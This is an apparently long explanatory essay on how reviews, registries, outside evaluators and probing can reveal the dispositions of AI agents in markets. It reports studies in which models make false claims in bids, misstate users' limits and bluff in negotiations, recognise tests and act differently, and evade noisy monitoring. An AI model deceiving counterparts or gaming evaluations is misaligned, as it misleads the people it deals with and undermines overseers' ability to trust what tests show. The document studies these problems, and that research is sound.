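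Customers can also do better by using an agent they know cheats than by walking away. In the customer's game, a customer whose agent cheats 5 per cent of the time averages 2.85, compared with 1 for walking away. Such an agent loses business because of its bad record only if customers can find a better agent.

### What a reputation is worth to the agent

Reviews can also make an agent behave better, if its operator wants to keep its customers. In the customer's game, cheating gains the agent an extra 2 immediately. If the cheating becomes public and customers leave for good, the agent earns 2 less on every later dealing. If a cheat becomes public with probability r, cheating loses more than it gains on average when the agent expects more than 1/r further dealings under the same name. If one cheat in a hundred becomes public, that threshold is 100 dealings, which a busy shop may have in a morning.

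This calculation assumes that customers trust the agent to begin with. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, showed when a seller can earn trust that customers don't yet have. In their model, a long-lived player meets a series of opponents who each play once but see all earlier play. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the player always takes the action it would most like to commit to. If the player cares enough about the future, its average payoff in any Nash equilibrium is close to what it would get if it could commit to that action.

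*Reputation Effects* (Mailath, 2007) illustrates the result with a firm that chooses between high and low effort while each customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product. The firm earns 2 from high effort and an expensive sale, 3 if it slacks on an expensive sale, and 1 if it slacks on a cheap one. If customers are sure the firm is an ordinary one, it may be stuck earning 1, because they expect it to slack and so buy the cheap product. The result changes if they think it might be a type that always works hard. If they expect an ordinary firm to slack today and it works hard instead, they conclude that it is the hard-working type and buy the expensive product from then on. An ordinary firm can therefore gain their trust by working hard for one day, on which it earns nothing. If it values tomorrow's income at 99 per cent of today's, it averages at least 1.98 in any equilibrium where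 nobody randomises.

A published specification could plausibly create that initial doubt, since it gives customers some reason to think an agent might be honest whatever the temptation. The other conditions are harder to meet. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) points out that a player who is likely to leave early may not last long enough to convince anyone. The result for simultaneous choices also needs modifying when opponents can't always tell strategies apart, as in the customer's game, where a customer who walks away never learns what the agent would have done. If fewer than a third of new agents are fair, customers without other information avoid them all, so none can start a record.

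A fair agent could get around this with an introductory discount. If 10 per cent of new agents are fair and the rest always cheat, a deal with a new agent is worth 0.3 on average, so a discount of 0.7 makes the deal as good as walking away. The fair agent earns 2.3 on its first deal and 3 on later ones. But an exploiting agent can offer the same discount, earn 4.3 by cheating, and come back under a new name. The discount works only if a new name is expensive or difficult to get.

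### Why a reputation fades

When customers see exactly what an agent does, a good reputation can last forever, because the first lapse would end it. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), shows that this changes when customers see only a noisy signal of its conduct, such as whether a meal was good. Their result, published in *Econometrica* in 2004, requires that:

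- any signal can follow any conduct, so one bad meal proves nothing;
- customers could tell different kinds of conduct apart if they saw enough signals;
- customers have a single best response to the conduct the player is known for, which is not an equilibrium of a one-off encounter;
- the player's type never changes.

Under these conditions, customers almost certainly learn in the end that an ordinary player is ordinary, however good its reputation was.

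This is because a good reputation makes each new complaint less damaging. With the complaint rates of 1 and 6 per cent used above, customers who are 93 per cent sure of an agent become 69 per cent sure after one complaint, while those who are 99.99 per cent sure become 99.94 per cent sure. An agent with that strong a reputation can cheat occasionally with almost no effect on customers' confidence, but over time the complaints add up and reveal that it cheats.

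This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's result, which concerns average earnings from the beginning, because a patient firm may profit from its reputation for years before losing it. But for customers, it means that a long and excellent record can give an agent a reason to start cutting corners. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation lasts only if something keeps renewing doubt about the player's type, for example if the type sometimes changes.

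### Many copies and frequent updates

Counterparts have plenty of that doubt about AI agents, since an operator can change an agent's type by editing a sentence in its instructions. Suppose a customer is 93 per cent sure that an agent is fair, then hears that an update had a 20 per cent chance of replacing it with a new agent, which would be equally likely to be fair or exploiting. The customer's confidence should fall to 84 per cent. The old reviews become less useful, but the agent also has more reason to keep earning good ones.

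Reviews of AI agents can also accumulate much faster than reviews of people. Copies of an agent with the same model and prompt share a disposition, so a review of one copy is evidence about all of them, whereas a review of one salesperson is little guide to a colleague. If a shop's agent serves 1,000 customers a day and they all report their experience, the 2,560 dealings needed to expose cheating on large orders accumulate in less than three days.

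Pooling reviews from different shops is less useful, because a customer can't tell from the average which shop refuses refunds. Ideally, each review would carry a code, like the hash used in attestation, that changed whenever the operator changed the model or the prompt. Customers could then see which reviews still applied without reading the prompt.

### Who writes the reviews

Reviewers on business software sites such as G2 mostly work for companies that use the product. A company may well give five stars to an AI support agent that talks customers out of refunds. Those customers can complain about the company on a consumer site such as Trustpilot, but their ratings also reflect its prices, deliveries and human staff.

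The problem is worse in negotiation, where a good result for the client can be a bad one for the other side. If an agent gets a higher price for a house by inventing a rival bid, the seller will probably recommend it, especially if the seller never finds out about the lie. Such reviews make an agent's disposition visible to future clients, who may hire it for conduct its counterparts would want to avoid.

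Counterparts may also not notice that they did badly. For example, reviews from the employees in Anthropic's Project Deal would not have revealed that the weaker model got worse prices.

Leaderboards mostly rank models by ability, speed and cost, so a high rank need not mean that a model is honest. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis to pick six leading models, then had them bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Nobody had told the models that they could deceive the client, but depending on the model, 84 to 94 per cent of bids contained at least one false claim.

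### Ratings in an open registry

The largest attempt to give AI agents a public reputation is ERC-8004, a standard for registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains (shared public ledgers). One registry gives each agent an identity, and another records feedback about the agent. A third is meant for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had put it into use on the main networks by mid-May 2026.

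The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) had clients write the feedback, and an agent authorised a client to do so when it accepted a task. A rival negotiator could not have rated the agent. The version that went live in January 2026 lets anyone rate an agent except its owner or operator. Counterparts can therefore leave ratings, but so can anyone willing to create a new account and pay a small transaction fee.

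Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3 to 15 per cent of those on each chain had a valid registration file that listed a service. They also looked for evidence that reviewers had ever dealt with the agents they rated, and for groups of reviewers whose accounts had first received money from the same source:

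| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ratings** | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| **Reviewers** | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| **Ratings without evidence of a payment or task** | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| **Reviewers flagged for shared funding** | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| **Rated agents with no ratings left once flagged reviewers are removed** | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| **Cost of lifting the median agent's score above 90** | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

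Unrelated people may get their first money from the same company's account, so shared funding doesn't prove that reviewers are fake. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores and reusing the same labels, which looks more like a script than a set of customers. Where agents also had other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

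The scores are easy to manipulate because the standard's built-in summary is a simple average. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 can reach 90 with ten more perfect ratings of 100, which cost less than three cents in total on Base. A single rating of 190 would do the same, because the registry accepts almost any number, including negative ones. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

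The standard does call for users to choose which reviewers to count, and for others to build services that assess reviewers. According to Xiong and colleagues, those services did not yet exist. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that a purchasing agent that pays anyone with a high score can lose any amount, because the registry does not limit how much the agent spends on the basis of a rating.

Some of the values record financial results rather than opinions. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were labelled "revenues", and the standard also gives trading returns as an example of what to record. An agent that gets more money from its counterparts would score higher on either measure.

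An agent can also sell its reputation. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* makes each identity a token that its owner can transfer, and the new owner can change the file that describes the agent. A developer on the *ERC-8004* discussion forum objected that the prompts behind these ratings "don't guarantee the same outcome when purchased or traded". In the customer's game, suppose one cheat in ten becomes public and the first report ends an agent's business. An exploiting agent that buys an identity with a clean record expects to cheat ten customers before that happens, and so earns 40 more than it would without that identity. The same identity is worth only 2 per dealing to a fair agent, which would therefore do better to sell if it had fewer than 20 dealings left.

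These results come from the first months of an experimental system with little money in it. The median agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments. Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each rating to a verified payment or task, using the median instead of the average, and making it more expensive to influence ratings as the stakes rise. These changes would probably help, although an operator could still pay its own agent from a second account and review the purchase.

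### Evaluators inside the developers

Experts with access to a developer can see more than any customer. In a pilot run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access in early 2026 to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that the pilot was meant to assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

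Outside evaluators gained more access that autumn. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

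Such evaluators could find evidence, unavailable to outsiders, that a developer trained a model toward something other than its published specification. Unlike bank examiners, they don't have a regulator's power, so their main sanction is publicity. The rules on redacting and delaying their findings therefore matter. Redacting a product's name could leave a customer unable to use a finding, and after a delay of a few months, the model it describes might no longer be on sale.

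So far, evaluators have focused on large-scale dangers. OpenAI had outside evaluators test GPT-5 on long-running autonomous work, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. A finding about deception would interest anyone who negotiates with the model. But a developer's own evaluators don't normally see how a bicycle shop has instructed its agent, so they can't warn customers about the shop's refund policy.

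### When small deviations go unnoticed

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Ely and Szentes (2024), gives a reason to doubt that any imperfect signal of performance is enough. In their model, firms use machines whose software divides output between consumer goods and new machines running the same software. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and uses the rest of its output to make goods, while a rogue machine makes more copies of itself and fewer goods.

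If buyers can identify each machine's software, the price of rogue machines can fall to zero. Firms then have no reason to power them, so they disappear. If buyers see only a noisy signal of how many copies a machine has made, the efficient outcome is unstable, no matter how precise the signal is. In the only stable outcome, machines produce only more machines, and people consume nothing.

Suppose the signal is the true number of copies plus an error of up to 0.1 either way, and the likelihood of an error falls in a straight line from its peak at zero error to zero at 0.1. Efficient machines make one copy each, so only signals above 1.1 look suspicious. A rogue machine that makes 1.05 copies produces such a signal 12.5 per cent of the time. If buyers destroy its copies whenever that happens, its lineage multiplies by 1.05 × 0.875, or 0.92, per generation and dies out. A rogue machine that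 makes 1.01 copies is caught only 0.5 per cent of the time, so its lineage multiplies by 1.005 and spreads. Making the deviation five times smaller divides the gain by five but the risk of detection by 25.

This depends on how the errors are distributed. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the second rogue machine would get caught 5 per cent of the time and its line would shrink by 4 per cent per generation. For gradual changes, such as slightly slower service or slightly less helpful advice, larger errors are probably rarer than smaller ones. But an agent that cheats outright half as often gives half as many customers grounds to complain, so its risk falls only in proportion to its gain.

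Buyers in the model also see one signal per machine and treat every signal in the normal range alike, because they are sure that all machines are efficient. A buyer who averaged 10,000 signals from copies of the same software would easily spot an extra 0.01 copies, since the typical error of that average is 0.0004. Much smaller deviations could go undetected, but they would spread very slowly. A rogue line whose share grows by 0.01 per cent per generation takes about 6,900 generations to double it. As rogue machines became common, buyers would also have more reason to look for them.

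Ely and Szentes assume that machines decide how many copies of themselves to make, and this is the assumption that fits today's agents least. Operators make that decision now, so an agent that treats customers worse spreads only if its operator profits. Operators can also restore an earlier prompt, whereas nobody in the model can rewrite a machine's software. The argument is therefore more convincing as a warning that ratings may reveal cheating but not a slow decline in how agents treat people. It doesn't show that markets for AI agents are heading for collapse.

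### Two simulated markets

Ying and colleagues also let their bidding agents learn from experience by reflecting on each session and rewriting their own instructions. The client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner from the bidders' public statements and never saw their actual abilities. When the rules allowed deception, one revision raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview from 12 to 56 per cent, and its bids also contained more false claims. A single revision is weak evidence for Ying and colleagues' description of deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy. The experiment also ended when the client chose a winner. A real client would discover during the job that the bidder had exaggerated and could warn the next client, so the result shows what happens in a market without reviews.

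The simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues had no buyers, only a fixed payment rule. In eight of the ten runs where that rule charged for tokens and accuracy collapsed, all the agents in the final round had prompts descended from a single original. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute the collapse to a correlation of 0.82 between token use and accuracy, which meant that selection against long answers was also selection against correct ones.

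Reviews could also spread habits that customers don't notice, if customers rated only what they noticed. For example, a support agent that closes every conversation in two minutes may get excellent ratings for speed, and operators who copy it may also be copying a habit of not mentioning refunds.

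## What can a counterpart learn by probing an agent?

Reviews describe how an agent treated other people, perhaps under an older prompt. To find out how it behaves now, a customer can probe it, for example by asking questions, making trial offers or placing a small order before a large one. Probing takes time and sometimes money, so customers will do it only if they expect the information to be worth more.

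### How much it is worth paying to look

Suppose a customer in the customer's game can pay c to learn an agent's type before deciding whether to deal. If x is the share of fair agents, the customer has three options:

- walk away, and get 1;
- deal without checking, and get 3x on average;
- check, deal only with fair agents, and get 1 + 2x − c on average.

As with fake labels, checking beats dealing blindly only if exploiting agents make up more than a share c of the market. It beats walking away only if x is above c/2. No market can meet both conditions if c is 2/3 or more.

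Below that price, the market reaches the same balance as it did when exploiting agents could copy a label for free, with a share c of exploiting agents and half the customers checking. Customers then earn the same whether or not they check:

| Cost of a check, c | Exploiting agents | Customers who check | Average earnings of a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 1% | 50% | 2.97 |
| **0.1** | 10% | 50% | 2.70 |
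| **0.3** | 30% | 50% | 2.10 |
| **0.6** | 60% | 50% | 1.20 |

Making checks cheaper reduces the number of exploiting agents, but it doesn't make customers check more often. Some exploiting agents always remain, because if there were none, customers would have no reason to pay for a check.

Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, found the same balance in a trust game with this structure. In their model, though, players either have or lack a costly ability to detect untrustworthy partners, rather than deciding each time whether to check. The ability spreads if those who have it earn more. The population then circles the balance without settling there. When untrustworthy players are rare, detection costs more than it saves, so it becomes less common. Untrustworthy players then spread until detection is worth its cost again.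 In earlier work where players chose each time whether to pay for information, a stable mixture was possible.

A person deciding whether to research a shop before buying a bicycle is making that kind of choice. A purchasing agent with a fixed routine of checks is closer to the inherited ability, at least until its developer revises the routine. Honesty in a market full of such agents might therefore rise and fall in waves.

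Fair agents can also be too rare to spread. If c is 0.1 and fewer than 5 per cent of agents are fair, checking lowers a counterpart's average payoff, so nobody looks for the fair ones. Güth and colleagues suggest that "zealots" who check regardless could let fair agents spread anyway. If 4 per cent of agents are fair, a zealot averages 0.98 instead of the 1 available from walking away, but every fair agent the zealot finds earns 3 instead of 1. Consumer groups and journalists who test agents for a living could do this.

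They also allow for checks that are sometimes wrong. If a check costs 0.1 and identifies each type correctly 90 per cent of the time, the share of exploiting agents settles at 27 per cent instead of 10 per cent. Even if the check were free, the share would be 18 per cent. Because AI agents are easy to probe, the accuracy of checks is probably a bigger problem for them than the cost.

### Why an AI agent is cheap to probe

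An AI agent starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones unless its operator has stored them. A car salesman would notice if the same person asked the same question fifty times, but a counterpart can restart an agent after every answer, change one detail at a time and have software run hundreds of conversations at once.

A counterpart that has a copy of the agent can go further and simulate the whole deal in advance. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) describe Alice, who is considering letting a company's AI manage her $100,000 of savings. If the AI cooperates, she and the company make $25,000 each. If it cheats, she loses everything. Without more information, she expects it to cheat and walks away. But if she can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI, there is an equilibrium in which she does so five times out of six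 and otherwise trusts it without checking, while the company cheats 7 per cent of the time. Alice then gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000. Walking away without simulating remains an equilibrium too, so being able to simulate the AI doesn't guarantee that she will trust it.

The 7 per cent is the cost of simulating divided by the $100,000 it can save. The formula gives a much smaller percentage when checks are automated. The *API-TAIL* audit of model suppliers sent 200 requests for less than $0.16. If a customer could test a shop's agent for that amount before risking $400 on a bicycle, the formula would put the share of exploiting agents at no more than one in 2,500.

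Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation allows an outcome that is better for both sides, provided it takes few enough resources. Their proof assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate. They warn that the other side might supply fake code or change it afterwards, and that the agent must not be able to tell a simulation from reality. A customer who can only chat with a shop's agent has less information than Alice. An agent that can change its behaviour without detection, as in the theorem on undetectable deviations, can pass any probe it recognises.

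### What a few answers reveal

The simplest probe is to ask the agent how it would behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested how much this reveals. They measured behaviour in nine evaluations, which covered lying under pressure, giving in to pushback and breaking policies, among other things. They then compared ways of predicting in which situations a model would behave worse. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 none:

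| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| **The model's description of its own behaviour** | 0.04 |
| **The model's description of capable AI agents in general** | 0.16 |
| **The model's behaviour in newly invented scenarios of the same kind** | 0.14 |
| **The model's description of its own behaviour, given the exact test questions** | 0.24 |
| **Another model's reading of its record in related situations** | 0.28 |
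| **The average behaviour of other models in the same situations** | 0.53 |

Asking an agent "would you mislead me?" is close to useless, and models underestimated their own rates of misbehaviour by 19 percentage points on average. Observing the model in invented scenarios was hardly better, except in the evaluation of agents turning against the people they work for, where the correlation was 0.56. A customer who wants to know how an agent handles refunds should therefore test it on refunds rather than on something that seems similar. The behaviour of other models was the best guide on average, but it failed on one of the two policy tests, where the correlation was −0.09.

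These correlations compare a single model's behaviour across situations. They don't show whether a few probes could pick out the more honest of two models, which may be easier.

People also find it hard to generalise from an answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, it was more often because the model had got something wrong.

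Vafa and colleagues then used a statistical model of these judgements to predict when people would rely on each of eight language models. GPT-4 performed best if people used a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, but worst if they required 99 per cent confidence, because its good answers made them too confident in its answers to other questions. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people made a related mistake, expecting an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

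Both experiments are about correct answers, and the models are old. It seems likely that people make the same mistake about honesty, but this is only a guess. For example, a customer who gets a frank answer about a cracked frame may well assume the agent will be frank about the refund policy too.

### The same agent in different words

Small changes in a probe can also change the result. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimated that models cooperated about 31 percentage points more often when the prompt described a game as sharing between friends than when it described the same game as business. That figure comes from reconstructing other researchers' published results for three models, so it is rough. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave models 490 prisoner's dilemmas with only the payoffs, and the vast majority of models defected. Models cooperated more when the dilemmas were presented as realistic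 stories, but adding the numerical payoffs to those stories reduced cooperation.

How much an agent cooperates also depends on the language used and the size of the payoffs. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models cooperated more in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 points. Claude stayed relatively cooperative even when the prompt encouraged selfishness. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied every payoff by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which should make no difference to a player who cares only about the payoffs. Cooperation across five models still varied by 15 points.

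A probe is most informative when it matches the real transaction in language, tone and amount. Its results also go out of date. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in 38 games and found that cooperation differed between developers and between generations of models, so a customer who has tested an agent may have to test it again after an upgrade.

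Some evidence points the other way. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models for 16 different judgements and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of experiments. They used some of a model's answers to estimate how strongly it believed something, then predicted its other answers from that one number. This worked well for the most capable models, even for a kind of question or a field that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the predictions. Weaker models were much less consistent.

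So the newest models may be more predictable than the experiments on wording suggest. But Smolin and Wilder looked at whether a model acts on its beliefs, and an agent that always does so could still use those beliefs to cheat.

### When the agent recognises a test

Suppose fair agents always pass a probe, and exploiting agents recognise a share t of probes and behave well during those. If t is 20 per cent and probing lowers a customer's payoff by 0.1, the share of exploiting agents rises only from 10 to 12.5 per cent, because more customers probe in response. But if t is above 50 per cent, probing can't limit the share of exploiting agents, because even if every customer probes, an exploiting agent's average payoff is 1 + 4t, which is more than a fair agent's 3.

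How often real models recognise tests depends heavily on the model and the test. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control robots, looked at hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible. The models suspected a test in 19 per cent of tasks with a single reply and 6 per cent of those where they kept control of the robot. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one evaluation reported in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being in a test in about 9 per cent of transcripts. These figures may be too low, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

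Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the tasks where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. In one case, though, a model guessed that it was probably supposed to pour a liquid in the test, and did the unsafe thing for that reason. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that added or removed such suspicions in a model's written reasoning. One found that this changed how often the model acted covertly, while another found at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

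*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one model because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. It also describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users, which a customer cannot do to a shop's agent.

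But customers have an advantage over laboratories, because their probes can be real transactions. A person who asks about returns and then buys a $5 bell looks like any other shopper. The shop's own software is more likely than the agent to detect the probing. It could flag an account that had opened 200 conversations without buying anything and route it to a more generous agent.

### When the agent's user is present

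An agent may also behave differently depending on whether the person it works for is involved. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,200 negotiations by eight models in seven games, such as selling a bicycle or dividing camping supplies. In half of them, both agents worked alone from written instructions. In the other half, one agent could consult its user privately and needed the user's consent to the final deal. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user. The user's preferences were the same in both versions.

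Agents with a user got 13.7 per cent more on average than those without one. They opened with more demanding offers, conceded in smaller steps and made 5.0 offers per negotiation instead of 2.9. They also presented a user's flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17 per cent of negotiations, compared with 3 per cent for agents without a user. In one case, the user had called a price "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side that the price was non-negotiable.

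Pan and colleagues also had a model look for misconduct in the transcripts, and ran further versions in which the user was less involved:

| User's involvement | Change in payout | Negotiations with misconduct toward the counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 2.6% |
| **Only stock replies such as "I'll leave it to you"** | −0.3% | 3.7% |
| **Real advice at the start, then stock replies** | +7.0% | 4.1% |
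| **Real advice throughout** | +13.7% | 5.5% |

The higher payouts depended on what the user said, but some of the extra misconduct appeared even when the user said nothing useful. Longer negotiations explain only about a third of the increase. It was largest for Claude Haiku 4.5, rising from 3.4 to 12.9 per cent. Three of the eight models showed no significant increase.

Much of this was milder than the word "misconduct" suggests. The most common kind was getting the state of the negotiation wrong, for example by saying that the counterpart had raised its offer by $1,000 when it had gone from $10,800 to $11,000. A counterpart can check that against its own records. Baseless pressure, such as threatening to go to buyers who didn't exist, is harder to check, and it rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent. Even at the higher rate, an agent would have a 40 per cent chance of getting through 100 trial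 negotiations without doing it.

A counterpart can't see the private channel between the agent and its user, so it may test an agent working alone and later negotiate with one whose user is involved. Real people may also affect agents differently from a simulated user. More reassuringly, misconduct had almost no correlation with payout, while demanding opening offers had a correlation of 0.39. If operators keep whatever earns more, these results suggest that they would select for tougher bargaining but not for false claims.

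### Learning an agent's disposition or its principal's secrets

Probing can also reveal information the principal has good reason to hide. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, studied whether a seller could infer the most a customer would pay from how the customer's agent shopped. The agent talked to a seller's agent about headphones for up to four turns. In half of the 720 conversations, it had a description of the customer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile, but no dollar figure. In the other half, it had only a maximum budget and orders to keep it secret. The amounts ranged from $50 to $500. A separate model then estimated the maximum from each conversation.

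When agents had a description of the customer, the estimates rose by $1.00 for each extra dollar the customer was supposed to be willing to pay, and average estimates ran from $88 to $510. When agents had a secret budget, the estimates rose by only $0.21 per dollar, and the averages ran from $111 to $222. Even with every mention of the customer's job, lifestyle and possessions removed from the conversations, the estimates still rose by $0.93 per dollar. The agents revealed how much the customer would pay through what they asked about and how they reacted to prices. For example, an agent for the graduate student wondered aloud whether a better pair was worth another $40.

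Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role in this experiment, including the customers. Alavi and Nozari decided what each imaginary customer would pay, so the result partly shows that the model's estimates match their own assumptions about what a graduate student spends on headphones. The average estimate was also too high at all six levels, so a seller who charged the full estimate would often lose the sale. But a seller can still decide which customers to offer a discount without an exact figure.

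Learning an agent's disposition can benefit both sides, whereas learning its principal's limit can help the counterpart at the principal's expense. In the customer's game, both sides' payoffs rise from 1 to 3 when a customer can recognise a fair agent. But if a seller discovers that a customer would pay $200 for headphones priced at $150, and raises the price to $190, the seller gains the $40 that the customer loses. Kovařík and colleagues prove that when one side's gain is always the other's loss, the ability to simulate the other player can never hurt the simulator or help the simulated player.

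Simulation can even hurt both parties. In another of their examples, two people could start a profitable business together, and one of them would keep the profits in a password-protected account. If the other can easily simulate that person's choice of password, the account owner expects a theft and refuses to start the business. Total transparency would therefore be a bad goal for AI agents, even fair ones.

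Ideally, a counterpart could test whether an agent keeps its word without learning how far it can push the agent's principal. Alavi and Nozari suggest using an intermediary to turn a personal description into a generic request, varying the description from one session to the next, or pooling many buyers so that a seller can't link a conversation to a customer. Each makes the agent's shopping less personalized. Varying or pooling identities would also make it harder for an honest buyer to build a good record.

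The same leak may help customers judge a shop's agent. A prompt that tells the agent to act like a ruthless salesman would probably affect everything it says, much as the description of the audiophile did. A single line telling it to refuse refunds is more like the secret budget, and may not show until a customer asks for a refund.

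## In theory, does visibility favour generous agents or agents that resist exploitation?

In the customer's game, an agent loses nothing by being visibly fair, because only the agent can cheat. But a rival negotiator can invent a competing bid, and a supplier's agent can take a deposit and deliver late. An agent that visibly puts up with such treatment may attract more of it.

### Three agents in a prisoner's dilemma

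Suppose an agent plays the earlier prisoner's dilemma against a selfish counterpart that knows the agent's type. The counterpart moves first and the agent replies. A generous agent always cooperates, an exploiting agent always defects, and a matching agent, the simplest kind of exploitation-resistant agent, copies the counterpart's move.

| Agent | Counterpart's payoff if it cooperates | Counterpart's payoff if it defects | What the counterpart does | Agent's payoff |
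|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | 3 | 5 | Defects | 0 |
| **Always defects** | 0 | 1 | Defects | 1 |
| **Matches** | 3 | 1 | Cooperates | 3 |

The matching agent does best because it makes cooperation the counterpart's most profitable choice. To do this, it has to see or predict the counterpart's move. When both sides act at the same time, it needs something like DupocBot's search for a proof that the other program will cooperate.

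Generous agents do better here when counterparts can't identify them. Suppose a share s of the agents in a market are generous, the rest are matching, and counterparts can't tell them apart. A counterpart that defects averages 1 + 4s, while one that cooperates gets 3. As long as fewer than half of the agents are generous, the risk of meeting a matching agent leads selfish counterparts to cooperate with everyone, and both types of agent earn 3. But if counterparts recognise a generous agent with probability p, they defect when they recognise it, so its average falls to 3 × (1 − p) while matching agents still earn 3.

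A matching agent, by contrast, needs counterparts to distinguish it from an exploiting agent. A counterpart that cooperates gets 3 from a matching agent and 0 from an exploiting one, while a counterpart that defects gets 1 from either. These are the payoffs of the customer's game, with defection in place of walking away, so the same threshold applies. Matching agents take over from any starting point only if p is above 1/2.

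An agent that resists exploitation can still exploit others. If 10 per cent of counterparts cooperate with everyone, an agent that cheats them and matches the rest averages a payoff of 3.2, compared with 3 for an agent that matches everyone.

### Types that treat different counterparts differently

Sethi and Somanathan (2001), in *Preference evolution and reciprocity*, studied people who want to help altruists and harm materialists, meaning people who care only about their own payoff. Each person has a level of altruism, α, between 0 and 1, and a number λ for how strongly they respond to other people's altruism. The weight that person i puts on person j's payoff is

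(αᵢ + λ(αⱼ − αᵢ)) / (1 + λ)

For example, someone with an α of 0.4 and a λ of 2 puts a weight of 0.13 on the payoff of a person just like them and −0.13 on a materialist's. They put a negative weight on the payoff of anyone with an α below 0.2.

Sethi and Somanathan showed that such people can spread through a population of materialists in games where each player's payoff depends on their own action and the total of everyone's actions, such as fishing in a shared lake. This holds whether or not people meet their own kind more often than by chance. The survival of pure altruism or pure spite depends more on the details of the selection process.

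Herold and Kuzmics (2009), in *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability*, reached a stronger conclusion by changing one assumption in the model of Dekel and colleagues. They let a type's preferences depend on the type it faces. They found that when players nearly always see each other's types, only types that discriminate can be stable in most games, except under a very weak definition of stability.

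Their argument uses a type that behaves normally with its own kind and tries to minimise everyone else's payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, it defects against outsiders, so a newcomer gets at most 1. This protects cooperation, but it can also protect worse outcomes. For example, if members of the population cooperate with one another at random half the time, they average 2.25. In the original model, newcomers with a secret handshake could upset this outcome because the established players didn't react to them. With the new type, the established players do react, so any outcome in which everyone plays the same way and averages more than 1 can last. The result that only efficient outcomes survive full observability therefore no longer holds.

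Recognition doesn't have to be perfect. In a prisoner's dilemma, players only need to detect that the other player isn't their own kind. Suppose the established players cooperate with their own kind and with anyone whose kind they can't tell. A newcomer that always defects then earns less than the established players if p is above 1/2, as an exploiting agent does in the customer's game.

Such a type resists exploitation but also defects against honest strangers. An AI agent that dealt fairly only with copies of itself would be an example, and human customers would not benefit from its success.

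Herold and Kuzmics also describe how a population that doesn't discriminate can become vulnerable without anyone noticing. Some agents may treat every existing type the same way the established agents do, but would give in to a type that hasn't appeared yet. They earn the same as the established agents, so nothing stops them from becoming common. When the new type arrives, it can take 5 from each of them. Something similar could happen if an operator rewrites its agent's prompt many times while the agent deals only with honest counterparts, since the operator's sales figures wouldn't show that the agent had become easier to cheat.

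### Mild generosity and the cost of responding

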